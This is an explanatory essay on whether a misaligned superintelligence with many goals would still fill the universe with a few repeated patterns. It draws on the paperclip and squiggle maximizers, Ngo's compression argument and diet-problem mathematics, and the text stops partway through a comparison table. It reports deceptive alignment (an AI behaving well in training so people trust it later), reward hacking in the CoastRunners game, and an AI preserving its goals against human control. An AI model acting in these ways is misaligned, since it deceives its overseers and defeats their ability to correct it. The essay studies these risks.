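# Why a superintelligence with many goals might still fill the universe with a few repeated patterns

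## The objection that a real AI would want many things

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) that wants only paperclips. Given enough power, it would turn the Earth, including the people on it, and then more and more of space into paperclips and paperclip factories. Writers on AI have used the example for more than twenty years to explain how a highly intelligent machine could wipe out humanity without malice.

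A common objection is that no real mind has only one goal. People want food, company, sleep, a good name and the safety of their children, and these wants often conflict. Evolution shaped human minds and companies shape AI systems through training, and neither process looks likely to produce a mind with a single desire. Those who raise this objection usually add that an AI that wants many things would make a world with many things in it, perhaps including people.

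In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, answers people who think that powerful AI will inevitably seize control. He writes that their argument tacitly assumes AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas his researchers find something messier. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations when it first learns from a huge volume of human writing. Amodei thinks later training mostly selects among the characters the model has already learned to play and does less to give it a new goal. He still thinks some AI systems could behave in coherent, persistent and destructive ways. His argument is about whether an AI would turn on people, and it doesn't address what an AI with mixed motives would build if it did get control.

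*Where I'm at with AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same doubt. It notes that human goals come with constraints, such as not murdering anyone on the way, and asks why an AI would not learn similar goals. Even the most pessimistic camp concedes part of this. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, says that an AI resembling a language model would plausibly end up with many preferences. The main disagreement is over what would follow from an AI having them.

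### Where the paperclips came from

The paperclip example dates from 2003, and two people have a claim to it. A participant in the forum discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* found that Wikipedia credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom, while a reader elsewhere had pointed to a message by Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. Yudkowsky sent it on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, which was for people interested in radical future technology. He mentioned the paperclips in passing and didn't present them as a new idea.

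In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that such a mind could have a sole goal as arbitrary as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper he returned to the example and imagined how this might happen. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts converting the planet to make paperclips.

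That same paper partly supports the objection about many drives. Bostrom described human beings as having competing drives that come and go with circumstances, and he doubted that people have any one top goal. A superintelligence "may be structured differently", he wrote, and he thought its builders should make sure that it was. He reasoned that an agent with one clear top goal will not rewrite that goal, because doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved, so a machine that starts out friendly will stay friendly. The single goal was therefore partly a recommendation to engineers, made when it was natural to picture them writing the goals in. Amodei compares present methods to growing something rather than building it, and these methods do not let developers write goals in directly.

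Yudkowsky came to think the paperclip example had taught people the wrong lesson. In October 2022 he complained on Twitter about readers who took it as a story about an AI that humans told to make paperclips. He says he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people aim for a sensible goal but the AI's internal workings settle on another that looks completely arbitrary from outside. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, distinguishes this from an outer alignment failure, in which people give the AI the wrong goal.

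Human appetites show how this can happen. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate well enough to raise children, but it left their descendants with a liking for sweetness, which a can of cola satisfies. Similarly, training an AI rewards behaviour and keeps whatever internal machinery produced it, and nobody checks whether that machinery aims at what the trainers intended. A *squiggle maximizer* is an AI that fills space with a small pattern worthless to humans. Yudkowsky now prefers to speak of "squiggles", meaning tiny molecular shapes, because nobody would think a customer had ordered them.

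The objection is stronger if an AI's goals arise by accident in training than if they come from a foolish instruction. One foolish instruction would probably give an AI one goal, but a training process that can leave behind one stray goal can presumably leave behind a hundred.

### The terms of the dispute

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent as choosing whatever has the highest expected number. Suppose a commuter rates getting home early and dry at 10, early and soaked at 2, and late but dry at 5. The bus always gets her home late but dry, so it is worth 5. With a one-in-four chance of rain, cycling is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and she cycles. With a three-in-four chance, cycling is worth only 4, and she takes the bus. The numbers summarize what she prefers and how strongly, even if she never calculates them.

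A *maximizer* is an agent that picks the available option with the highest expected utility. A shopper who compares every kettle in the shop and buys the best one is a maximizer, at least about kettles, while a shopper who takes the first that looks all right is not. A maximizer doesn't need perfect knowledge. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky requires only that when the agent has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

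Nothing so far limits a maximizer to wanting one thing. A *weighted sum of goals* is a utility function that scores each goal separately, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Someone looking for a flat might mark each one out of ten for quiet and for size, and count quiet three times and size twice. A flat with 8 for quiet and 4 for size gets 32. Another with 5 and 9 gets 33 and narrowly wins, even though quiet matters more to the buyer. Yudkowsky has given an AI version, which the blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes in his reply to Amodei: two points for each expected paperclip, three for each staple, a thousand for each giant mechanical clock, and so on through a hundred other terms. An agent with that formula cares about a great many things and is still a maximizer in the full sense. (Goals can also combine in other ways. The drives inside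 a mind might bargain with one another, like a family planning a holiday.)

Goals also differ in how quickly an agent can have enough. With a *linear goal*, each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last, just as the thousandth bottle returned for a deposit pays as much as the first. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer has a linear goal, and its utility rises linearly with the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. With a *saturating goal*, the value approaches a ceiling, so further resources soon add almost nothing. A first smoke alarm makes a house much safer, a second helps somewhat, and a twentieth makes hardly any difference. Many human wants seem to be of this kind. One contributor to the discussion around *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* expects that, with the resources of the universe to draw on, their own selfish desires would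 "get saturated almost immediately" and leave nearly everything for others. The terms in Yudkowsky's formula also level off, each at its own rate.

A *pattern* is a repeatable arrangement of matter or computation, from a molecule to a whole simulated society. A brick is a pattern, and so is a song file. An agent is *tiling* when it uses most available resources to make copies of one pattern or a few, as a builder covers a bathroom floor with one or two tile designs. It is still tiling if it uses a small share of those resources for something else.

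### Four questions that people run together

The objection is that a real AI would want many things, so its future would be rich and perhaps have room for us. This argument combines four questions: how many goals the AI has, how many kinds of thing it builds, how complex each kind is, and whether people are among them. Answering one of these settles much less about the others than it seems to.

An AI with only one goal could still make millions of kinds of things. If it wanted as many species of beetle as possible to exist, a second population of a species it already had would not help, so it would have to keep inventing new species, along with the plants and climates they need.

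Variety might also arise without anyone wanting it. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, suggests that paperclip production could produce exploration, cooperation, conflict, evolution and perhaps even culture as side effects. He imagines rogue machines living in or around the larger system as viruses live in bodies, just elusive enough to survive its defences. "A barren objective does not necessarily produce a barren world", he writes. This variety is less secure than the beetles. A paperclip maximizer has reason to eliminate anything that reduces paperclip production, so Arun's ecosystem lasts only where the variety helps production or the maximizer fails to get rid of it.

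Suppose an AI has a hundred goals, and each is to make as many objects as possible with a certain property, such as being red, being round, being sweet or having a stone in the middle. A cherry has all four of these properties. If one kind of object can have all hundred without taking many more resources to make, the AI can serve every goal by making that object over and over. If some of the properties conflict, the AI may need several kinds of object, but we can't tell how many from the number of goals alone.

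A repeated pattern can also be complex, although people tend to picture something small and dull, and the word "squiggle" encourages this. The pattern could be a simulated city of a million residents, each with a job and a past, living through a single day. An AI that ran that same day on every computer it could build would be tiling in the strict sense, because the billionth copy would contain nothing that was not in the first. The giant mechanical clocks in Yudkowsky's formula are more complex than a squiggle but simpler than the city.

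Whether people are present is a separate matter. The beetle world is extremely varied but may have nobody in it. The repeated city has a population, if simulated residents count as people. A mostly tiled universe might still have one untouched planet where humans live. Even goals that mention people don't guarantee that there will be any. Multicore and colleagues point out that an AI that wanted only to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporizing every human being, and one that wanted more smiles could fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces that belong to no one. Some writers on AI judge outcomes from what they call a cosmopolitan standpoint, which is ready to value minds and ways of life very strange to us. From that standpoint, a future without humans would still be worth a good deal if it contained a civilization of happy aliens, but not if it were a galaxy of squiggles.

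Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Amodei holds that real models have many humanlike motivations, so theories built on one narrow goal describe them badly. Yudkowsky holds that the number of goals is irrelevant, because a superintelligence that wants a hundred things would bring the same results as one that wants paperclips. Zvi thinks the psychological complexity of present models reflects their limitations and should disappear as those limitations do. Arun argues that even one barren goal could leave an interesting world behind.

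Some of these claims address different questions. Amodei discusses how many goals an AI has, and Arun discusses how many kinds of thing would come to exist. Yudkowsky speaks of the same results in the context of the danger to humanity, so his claim could be true of an AI that killed everyone and then built something endlessly varied. Concluding that the universe would be filled with a few repeated patterns requires a further argument about the most efficient way to satisfy a goal.

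## The case that many goals still end in repetition

Yudkowsky takes an AI's goals as given and asks what the best way to serve them would look like. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked in 2024 which goals a very intelligent machine would develop. Both arguments conclude with a universe full of small repeated things, but an objection to one may not apply to the other.

### A hundred terms in the formula

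Yudkowsky claims that a hundred goals bring "exactly the same results" as one. He says writers on AI risk talk about a single goal because it is easier to explain. They can discuss how many paperclips an AI expects from an action without mentioning ninety-nine other terms in every sentence. He compares critics of this simplification to conspiracy theorists who reject a calculation about burning jet fuel because it leaves out relativity, even though including relativity would change the answer by far too little to matter.

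He also objects to the word "monomaniacal". A creature that cared only about sorting specks of dust into heaps, each with a prime number of specks, would find humans monomaniacal, because we spend all our time on love, food, music and money and none on the heaps. We want many things, but the creature could not talk us into wanting prime heaps. An AI that wanted a hundred things we don't care about would look just as monomaniacal to us.

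The terms in his formula level off, but this only moves resources from one item on the list to another. Suppose the AI gets three points for each staple until it has a trillion, after which more staples are worth almost nothing. It would then put its remaining resources into paperclips or giant clocks, depending on which earned more points. Anything missing from the list would still get nothing. How many of the hundred items the AI would build depends on how many resources each one takes and how fast its term levels off.

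So far the argument is about the value of the future. Yudkowsky's essential claim is that none of the hundred things would be beings who enjoy life and care about one another, because he thinks the chance that a hundred accidental goals would include this is close to zero. But a hundred worthless things could still make a varied universe. He has a separate reason for expecting small, numerous objects, based on the resources needed to make them.

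### The cheapest thing that still counts

People don't make paperclips the size of skyscrapers, and they buy cookies that cost a dollar, not a hundred thousand dollars. Yudkowsky argues that even when we are having fun, we try not to use vastly more resources than the fun requires, because that would leave us with less fun later. He expects AIs with a wide range of utility functions to economize in the same way. If an AI gets one point for each thing it makes, it scores highest by making each thing as small as it can be and still count.

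Suppose an AI gets a point for every clock, where a clock is any device with a part that turns at a steady rate. A tonne of brass would make one tower clock, or fifty thousand clock movements of twenty grams each. If a device of a million atoms also qualifies, the same brass makes about 10²² of them. The AI gets no extra points for the tower clock's handsome case or chime.

Let R be the resources available, s the amount that goes into each object, and v(s) the score for an object of that size. The AI can make R/s objects, so its total score is R × v(s)/s, and it should choose the size that gives the highest score per unit of resources. If every object above some minimum size scores one point, the best size is the minimum. But if doubling an object's size quadruples its score, v(s) grows as s² and the score per unit keeps rising with size. The AI should then put everything into one huge clock,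 which would still maximize its score but repeat nothing. It would make many tiny clocks only if its goal counted clocks and gave no extra credit for big ones.

Writers on AI safety call the general tendency behind this *edge instantiation*, meaning that the option with the highest score tends to be an extreme one. Suppose a charity has £10,000 and judges its plans by how many meals they provide, counting anything with at least 500 calories as a meal. If it had to choose among three local caterers, it would pick the cheapest, at perhaps £4 a head, and 2,500 people would have an ordinary dinner. If it could consider every possible way of delivering 500 calories, the winner may well be a small cup of cooking oil at about 10p, which makes 100,000 meals. The score left out taste and nourishment, so the search sacrificed both completely to save money. A score that was a decent guide to three caterers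 became a terrible one once the options were unlimited. A more powerful optimizer has more options, so it should tend to find stranger winners.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program never finished the race. It kept circling in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. One reader of Ngo's argument thought this was close to Yudkowsky's real reason for talking about squiggles. If any part of an AI's motivation adds up points in this way, the AI will look for the best way to satisfy that part. If numbers matter, the best way is presumably to make many copies of something microscopic.

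Adding goals makes the result less extreme only when the new goals reward qualities that the existing goals ignored in the same objects. If the charity also scores itself on blankets and shoes, it will hand out cups of oil, very thin blankets and very flimsy shoes, because neither new score depends on whether the meals are decent. A score for how much people enjoyed their food would change what it serves. An AI with a hundred goals about unrelated things could therefore produce something like a hundred extremes. If its goals were all about the same thing, it might make something quite well rounded. The paperclips, staples and giant clocks in Yudkowsky's example are largely unrelated.

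### One in four, give or take

Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with goals its makers didn't intend, would mainly value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before that day. His rough guess was that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, and he thought this was probably not off by more than one or two orders of magnitude.

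That margin is enormous. One in four means odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying or dividing those odds by ten gives a range from about 3% to 77%, and a factor of a hundred gives 0.3% to 97%. Yudkowsky's estimate also covers only *tiny* patterns, so it excludes an AI that tiles by building a trillion copies of the same giant clock.

Yudkowsky could be this vague because his case doesn't depend on the squiggles being small. He says nickel squiggles as big as a solar system would be just as worthless, even on a very generous view of what has value. He also wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals were far more complicated than human ones. Training might create preferences much faster than evolution and experience created ours, and the AI might keep many of them after thinking them over, though he doubts it. Or the AI might introduce a lot of odd, detailed noise into its goals when it first examined them,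 and that noise might become permanent. An AI like that could build something very intricate. Yudkowsky is confident that the result would be worthless, but much less confident that it would be small and repetitive.

### Why the imagined AIs all like patterns

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that the AIs in these stories look a lot like total utilitarians, who think we should produce the greatest possible sum of happiness. Both want to cover the universe with one highly optimized kind of stuff, and they disagree only about which kind. Carlsmith grants that a misaligned AI could in principle want to cure cancer, or have some tangle of half-learned goals left over from training. But in Yudkowsky-style discussions, he says, the AI tends to want tiny molecular objects. These discussions also portray humans as if we mainly wanted to fill the galaxies with our own favourite pattern.

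Carlsmith thinks this leaves out a large part of what people care about. He describes an imaginary sect of humans who love paperclips, obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend their own money on paperclips, which they stack in garages and warehouses. A liberal society would have no more reason to object to them than to stamp collectors. He also thinks that if one of us woke up among peaceful aliens who spent everything they had on paperclips, the right thing would probably be to leave them mostly alone, even if we had the power to convert their factories to something more fun. These preferences concern how to treat others and what belongs to whom, rather than what kind of stuff to make more of.

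The terms Yudkowsky names in his hundred-term formula all count objects. A utility function could also depend on whether the AI had broken a promise, or on how coherent the history of the universe was as a whole. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples but had an overriding rule against taking what belonged to others would still be a maximizer, but it would fill only what it could honestly acquire with paperclips and staples. People who say that a real AI would want many things may be thinking of goals like these.

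On niceness, Yudkowsky replies that respect for those with different values is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and will not appear in AIs by default in any form we would like. Carlsmith quotes this reply and accepts that it may be right. But an AI without this respect could still have goals that don't depend on how many of some object exist. Someone who expects tiling needs a reason to think that goals that do are more likely than goals that don't, and Ngo offers one.

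### Ngo's argument from compression

Ngo offers the argument as a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's ideas in terms that make sense to him, without claiming to believe it. He says that Yudkowsky might not endorse it either, and Yudkowsky does disagree with the emphasis on compression. When a reader recalled Yudkowsky's view that an AI wanting sixteen things is as deadly as an AI wanting one, Ngo replied that his argument works equally well for many goals. He was trying to explain why some of them would be tiling goals.

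Ngo begins with the idea that intelligence is the ability to find and exploit patterns. Someone who recognizes a cat in a photograph can remember "cat", plus any details that are unusual for a cat, instead of every dot of colour. Compression software saves space in roughly the same way. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has long argued that intelligence is closely tied to compression, and he set up a prize for compressing text. Ngo thinks the success of AI systems that learn by predicting their data has vindicated Hutter. Ngo expects strong forces to push a superintelligence's representations, its internal descriptions of things, to become highly compressed. He doesn't say which part of training would do this. Scientists also reach compact theories in many ways, including arguments with colleagues and flashes of insight.

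Ngo then suggests that the goals with the shortest descriptions are those that can be scored piece by piece. For example, a gardener can score a lawn by its daisies by dividing it into squares, counting the daisies in each and adding up the results. To score the whole garden for harmony, she has to consider how everything in it goes together. The pieces an agent scores can be periods of time, regions of space, separate features or possible outcomes. Ngo thinks that, all else equal, smaller pieces make for a simpler goal. One could check a speck of space a billionth of a metre across for a molecule of a particular shape, but not for freedom or justice.

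The simplest goals would also apply everywhere. An AI that wanted as many squiggles as possible in one room would need to know whether the cupboard counts and what happens if a wall is removed, because "room" is a human concept without exact boundaries. The region of space that our actions could ever affect has a much clearer boundary, set by physics, so a goal covering all of it may be simpler to state, although vastly more ambitious. In an earlier version, Ngo favoured goals with no limit, until Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, pointed out that unbounded utility functions break the rules of rational choice. A goal that an AI can score in tiny pieces and that applies everywhere is more or less the goal of filling the universe with squiggles. Ngo calls arguments of this sort very vague and speculative, and claims only to have made the conclusion plausible.

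Training is an obvious obstacle, because developers reward useful behaviour and squiggles are useless. Ngo answers that an AI might understand that it was in training and behave well so that people would trust it later, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. Almost any ambitious goal would then lead to the same good behaviour. Rewards based on behaviour would no longer keep the AI's goals from changing, and a general pressure towards simplicity could gradually make those goals simpler. An AI might start with the goals its developers intended and end up wanting squiggles, with no change in its behaviour.

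Ngo finds a human precedent in utilitarianism. Most people value honesty, dignity, kindness and much else, but utilitarians reinterpret these values as rough guides to a single overriding one, the total amount of welfare. Hedonic utilitarians go further and count only pleasure as welfare. The most extreme of them don't mind whether the pleasure occurs in human minds, and talk about filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. If scientists discovered the smallest brain circuit that could feel pleasure, this would mean filling the universe with copies of it. Ngo hypothesizes that AIs might arrive at similar motives for similar reasons, with a pattern that appeals even less to everyone else. He adds that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, which he finds somewhat worrying.

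Ngo's readers were less impressed by the precedent of hedonic utilitarians. One pointed out that only a small minority of philosophers hold the pure view, and another that people who profess it may still raise families and listen to complex music. Ngo agreed that most of them aren't fully committed, but he still found it striking that they care about hedonium at all. He and Carlsmith have both noticed that these utilitarians resemble an AI that fills the universe with one pattern, but they draw different lessons from this. Carlsmith wants people who think about AI to remember the parts of human ethics that utilitarian thinking tends to neglect, such as tolerance and respect for boundaries, while Ngo treats the resemblance as a hint about what powerful minds will come to want. Hedonic utilitarians show that a person can reason their way to hedonium, but they are weak evidence that minds in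 general would, because most people who follow the same reasoning don't fully accept its conclusion.

### Do smarter minds have simpler goals?

More intelligent animals seem to have more complex goals, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence makes goals simpler. A dog has more complex goals than a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, and people have more complex goals than dogs. The reader who raised this objection added that the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems most of us couldn't understand. Tao probably represents calculus more compactly than an ordinary student does, but he also knows a great deal of mathematics that the student cannot represent at all, so his representation of mathematics may well be larger overall. Another reader considered defending Ngo by arguing that a smarter mind can draw finer distinctions and so discover extremely simple new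 goals, but rejected this defence because finer distinctions would make complicated new goals just as easy to discover.

An AI's goal can also get a shorter description without changing. Suppose a basic program chooses from the numbers 1 to 10, and its goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. After an upgrade gives it the concept of an even number, it can describe that goal in a word or two, but it will still pick from the same five numbers. On this view, learning more about the world lets an AI describe the facts more compactly but doesn't change its goals.

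Ngo doubts that facts and goals are so separate. He says that wanting something is a lot like believing it would be good, and he thinks old goals often don't survive a better understanding of the world. For example, someone who believes the Earth is flat might want to reach its edge. After learning that the Earth is round, they could keep the same goal only by imagining a physics in which an edge exists. It would be more natural to adopt a related goal that is simple in the new terms, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles. In a milder case, someone has a goal about air, which they think is a basic substance, and then learns that it is mostly nitrogen and oxygen. They have to decide whether a slightly different mixture still counts, or the same mixture at a much higher pressure. Settling every such case would make the goal very complicated, so they might end up caring about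 gases in general.

These examples show that learning can change a goal as well as its description, but not that the change leads towards squiggles. Ngo suggests "going into space" and "pushing the frontiers of human exploration" as replacements for the goal of reaching the edge of the Earth, and nobody can score either of them in tiny separate pieces.

Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal doesn't settle the matter either way. Ngo points out that the thesis is about which minds are possible, while his own argument is about which are likely. A superintelligence *could* have a goal about phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning things gave off, but we should expect few to have one.

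One reader questioned whether simple goals must be about small things, using image-recognition networks as an example. These networks typically process a picture in layers, with early layers detecting edges and later ones detecting whole objects. A late layer may have a single unit that becomes active whenever the picture contains a dog, which is a very compact representation of something spread across much of the picture. An AI that built its goals from features like this could care about things as large as dogs or cities. Ngo replied that the network's representation of a dog should include the units for fur, noses and barking, since otherwise every concept with its own unit would count as equally simple. The reader answered that knowing an animal is a dog is mostly enough to predict whether it will bark.

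The reader has a point, and Ngo's reply creates another problem for his own argument. If "dog" is a complicated concept because recognizing dogs takes so much knowledge, then intelligence gives a mind complicated concepts as well as compact ones. Still, the objection weakens the case for small patterns more than the case for repeated ones. An AI that simply wanted as many dogs as possible would probably breed the smallest animal that counted as a dog and fill the universe with it.

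Other readers doubted that the simplest goals would be about the physical universe. A language model takes in text and produces text, so a goal about its own answers might be much simpler for it than a goal about how matter is arranged across the universe. An AI might also care about mathematical structures or how abstract programs behave. It would then have reason to fill space with computers, which might be identical machines running an endless variety of calculations. Whether that future was repetitive would depend on whether one looked at the hardware or the calculations.

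### Ngo's second thoughts

Ngo himself weakened the argument in a follow-up. Compressed knowledge takes up little space, but it is slow to use. In theory all of chemistry follows from the basic laws of particle physics, but working out every reaction from those laws would take far too long. Any efficient mind therefore stores a huge number of facts alongside its compact principles. One reader had similarly objected that an AI with plenty of storage has no reason to keep simplifying its ideas once doing so stops being useful.

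Ngo's example is a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution. The ranger still knows all the old facts about the animals in the park, but can now use the theory to organize them and to guess how a newly arrived species will behave. Ngo proposes that greater intelligence makes knowledge more systematic in this sense, with the details organized under a few simple principles.

Ngo expects the same thing to happen to goals. An AI with many conflicting goals and no easy way to settle the conflicts would struggle to act coherently. If it pursued those goals hard, it would also keep running into odd cases that its concepts didn't cover. Moral philosophers have this trouble with thought experiments, and they respond either by adding exceptions to their theories or by accepting very unwelcome conclusions. Ngo concludes that AIs, too, would come under pressure to simplify what they ultimately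 want. But the ranger kept all the details, and it isn't clear why an AI couldn't likewise put its hundred goals in order without dropping any. The revised argument seems to answer the complaint about speed but make squiggles less likely.

An AI would also have its own reasons to prevent the drift. Bostrom's point that an agent will not rewrite its one top goal applies equally to an agent that has a hundred goals. Ngo thinks an AI might even give up some of its intelligence to keep its goals as they are. Human attempts to control an AI's goals might fail as it became more capable, but the AI's own wish to preserve them would not weaken in the same way. He describes this as an intuition, and it is little reassurance about misaligned AI in general, because an AI could be just as determined to preserve goals that were terrible for us. But it led him to look for a theory of ideal agents that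 treats keeping existing goals as no less important than simplicity.

Much would then depend on which goals the AI had when it became able to protect them. If they had already been reduced to making squiggles, it would protect that goal. If not, it might keep a large, untidy collection of goals indefinitely. Yudkowsky's reasoning about resource use would still apply to every goal in that collection that depended on the number of objects, because the reasoning doesn't require the goals to become simpler.

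## How a maximizer divides resources among its goals

Suppose for now that an AI values three items from Yudkowsky's formula and never has enough of any of them. It gets 2 points for each paperclip, 3 for each staple and 1,000 for each giant clock, and only steel is scarce. If a paperclip takes a gram of steel, a staple a thirtieth of a gram and a clock a tonne, then a gram earns 2 points as a paperclip, 90 as staples and a thousandth of a point as part of a clock. The AI should make only staples. It still wants paperclips, but each gram it made into a paperclip would earn 88 fewer points than it would as staples, so the AI would melt down any paperclips it found.

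With linear goals and one resource, the AI always spends the entire supply on the pattern that earns the most points per unit of resource, counting points from all the goals, unless there is an exact tie. Doubling the supply of steel doubles the number of staples and changes nothing else. Changing the goals' weights can change which pattern the AI makes, but it still makes only one. If the AI valued a clock at more than 90 million points, it would stop making staples and put all its steel into clocks.

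### When more than one resource is scarce

Suppose the AI is short of energy as well as steel. It has 1,000 units of each and can make three kinds of machine. A heavy machine takes 3 units of steel and 1 of energy and is worth 5 points. A hot machine takes 1 unit of steel and 3 of energy and is also worth 5 points. A plain machine takes 2 units of each and is worth 4 points.

If the AI made only heavy machines, it would earn about 1,667 points before running out of steel, with two-thirds of its energy unused. Making only plain machines would earn 2,000. The best plan is to make 250 heavy machines and 250 hot ones, which uses all the steel and energy and earns 2,500.

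The AI never needs all three kinds of machine. One heavy machine and one hot machine together use 4 units of steel and 4 of energy, the same as two plain machines. The pair earns 10 points and the two plain machines earn 8, so an AI making all three kinds could keep swapping plain machines for pairs until it had no plain ones left. If each plain machine earned 6 points instead, the AI would swap pairs for plain machines until it ran out of heavy or hot ones. If the pair and the two plain machines earned the same, the AI could swap in either direction without losing points.

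*Linear programming* is the mathematics of problems like this, where outputs and resource use grow in proportion and the limits are fixed totals. With m resource limits, at least one best plan uses at most m patterns. Any m + 1 patterns allow a swap that leaves the use of all m resources unchanged, because m equations can't determine m + 1 quantities. The number of goals doesn't affect this limit, so an AI that added up a thousand linear goals and was short of only steel, energy and time would need at most three patterns.

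### The cheapest adequate diet

In the classic real case, the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would keep a man adequately fed (*The Cost of Subsistence*, 1945). As Garille and Gass (2001) restate the problem, a moderately active man weighing 154 pounds must get at least the recommended amounts of nine nutrients, including calories, from a list of 77 foods. The same rule applies even though these limits are minimums and the AI's were maximums. Smith (1961), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, notes that nine requirements restrict the diet to at most nine foods.

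Stigler had no exact method, so he used trial and error to find a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. Soon afterwards the mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method, a systematic way to solve linear programs, and in 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators tested it on Stigler's figures. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls that the work took them about 120 working days in total. The cheapest diet cost $39.69 and also had five foods, with beef liver in place of evaporated milk.

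Five foods can meet nine requirements because a food chosen for one nutrient often supplies plenty of another. Smith solved his own version with eight nutrients and about thirty foods, minimizing calories instead of cost. His answer was haddock, forty lettuce leaves, turnip tops and wheat germ. Those four foods provided nearly five times the vitamin A he required and seven times the vitamin C, so he didn't need a separate food for either vitamin. Bassi (1976) met 16 requirements with seven foods.

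INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) describes a later update of Stigler's problem that used newer nutritional standards and whose solution included 12 of the 77 foods. Despite this variety, the quantities are unusual. A man's daily ration includes more than seven tablespoons of lard but only a twelfth of an orange and about a third of a gram of beef liver.

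Having more options to choose from doesn't add much variety either. UN agencies now use least-cost diets to monitor whether people can afford to eat well. *Are healthy foods affordable?* (Masters, Wallingford and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding foods to a list of about a hundred has no effect on the result, because the extra items are more expensive versions with more packaging or processing. Similarly, an AI that could design a trillion patterns would have no use for most of them. It would use a new design only if that design served its goals with fewer resources than a mixture of the old ones could.

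Dantzig once tried to live on the output of such a program. His doctor had told him to lose weight, so he set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and asked a computer to choose from more than 500 foods. The program was to maximize his feeling of fullness, which he measured by the weight of the food minus its water. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He limited the cubes to three and got two pounds of bran. When he limited the bran, the program replaced it with two pounds of molasses. (His wife then took over the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.)

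With each new limit, Dantzig's program moved to the next extreme, much as an AI moves its resources to the next goal on its list when one levels off. But enough limits of the right kind do add variety. Wallingford and Masters (2025) explain that early diet problems mostly set minimums for a few nutrients, so their solutions contained extreme quantities of a few foods. Later versions also set maximums and cover more nutrients, which makes the diets more varied and easier to eat. Nutrient limits still don't account for whether a meal is pleasant, and Stigler himself wrote, "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone."

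### Treating goals as nutrients

So far the AI has added its goals together, but the diet problem also shows what happens when it combines them in some other way. Suppose it has k goals, and each depends only on a total, such as the number of red things or hours of music. Suppose also that there is one scarce resource and that each pattern has constant returns, meaning that doubling the resources spent on it doubles everything it provides.

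Suppose the AI has found its best possible plan, by whatever rule it uses to rank outcomes, and the plan uses a million patterns. The plan reaches some total for each of the AI's k goals. Finding the mixture of patterns that reaches at least those totals with the fewest resources is a diet problem, with the totals as the k nutritional requirements, so some such mixture has at most k patterns. It uses no more resources than the original plan and does at least as well on every goal. Any rule that never ranks an outcome lower for doing better on a goal must therefore rank this mixture at least as high as the original plan.

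With k goals, k patterns are therefore always enough, whether the rule for combining the goals is a sum, a product, the score of the worst-served goal or a bargain among them. This rests on a geometrical theorem that Constantin Carathéodory proved in 1911, which implies that any mixture of patterns gives the same totals as some mixture of at most k + 1 of them. The best outcomes lie on the outer edge of what is possible, where k patterns are enough. If m resources are scarce instead of one, the same argument gives a limit of k + m − 1.

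The theorem is a good answer to the objection that bargaining among an AI's drives must produce more variety than adding them up. It is much weaker against the objection that the AI will have a great many drives, because a billion goals may need a billion patterns. A universe with a billion kinds of object would not look repetitive, even if it contained a billion copies of each.

The theorem shows only that at least one best plan is this simple, and others may be just as good. If an AI counts paperclips and doesn't care which way they bend, it can bend half of them the other way without making its plan any worse. But even a tiny difference breaks a tie. Smith's second-best diet replaced the wheat germ in the best one with cabbage, which raised the total from 349.06 calories to 349.28. Most people would happily alternate between the two, but a strict maximizer would eat wheat germ every day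 to save a fifth of a calorie.

### When one compromise beats two specialists

Suppose an AI has two goals and three patterns to choose from. Each unit of resources adds 10 points to the first goal only if spent on pattern A, 10 points to the second goal only if spent on pattern B, and 6 points to each goal if spent on pattern C. The AI could combine the goals by adding the two goals' totals with equal weight. It could also add the logarithms of the totals, which ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the totals, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

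| Plan for one unit of resources | First goal | Second goal | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| All C, if C gives (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| All C, if C gives (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

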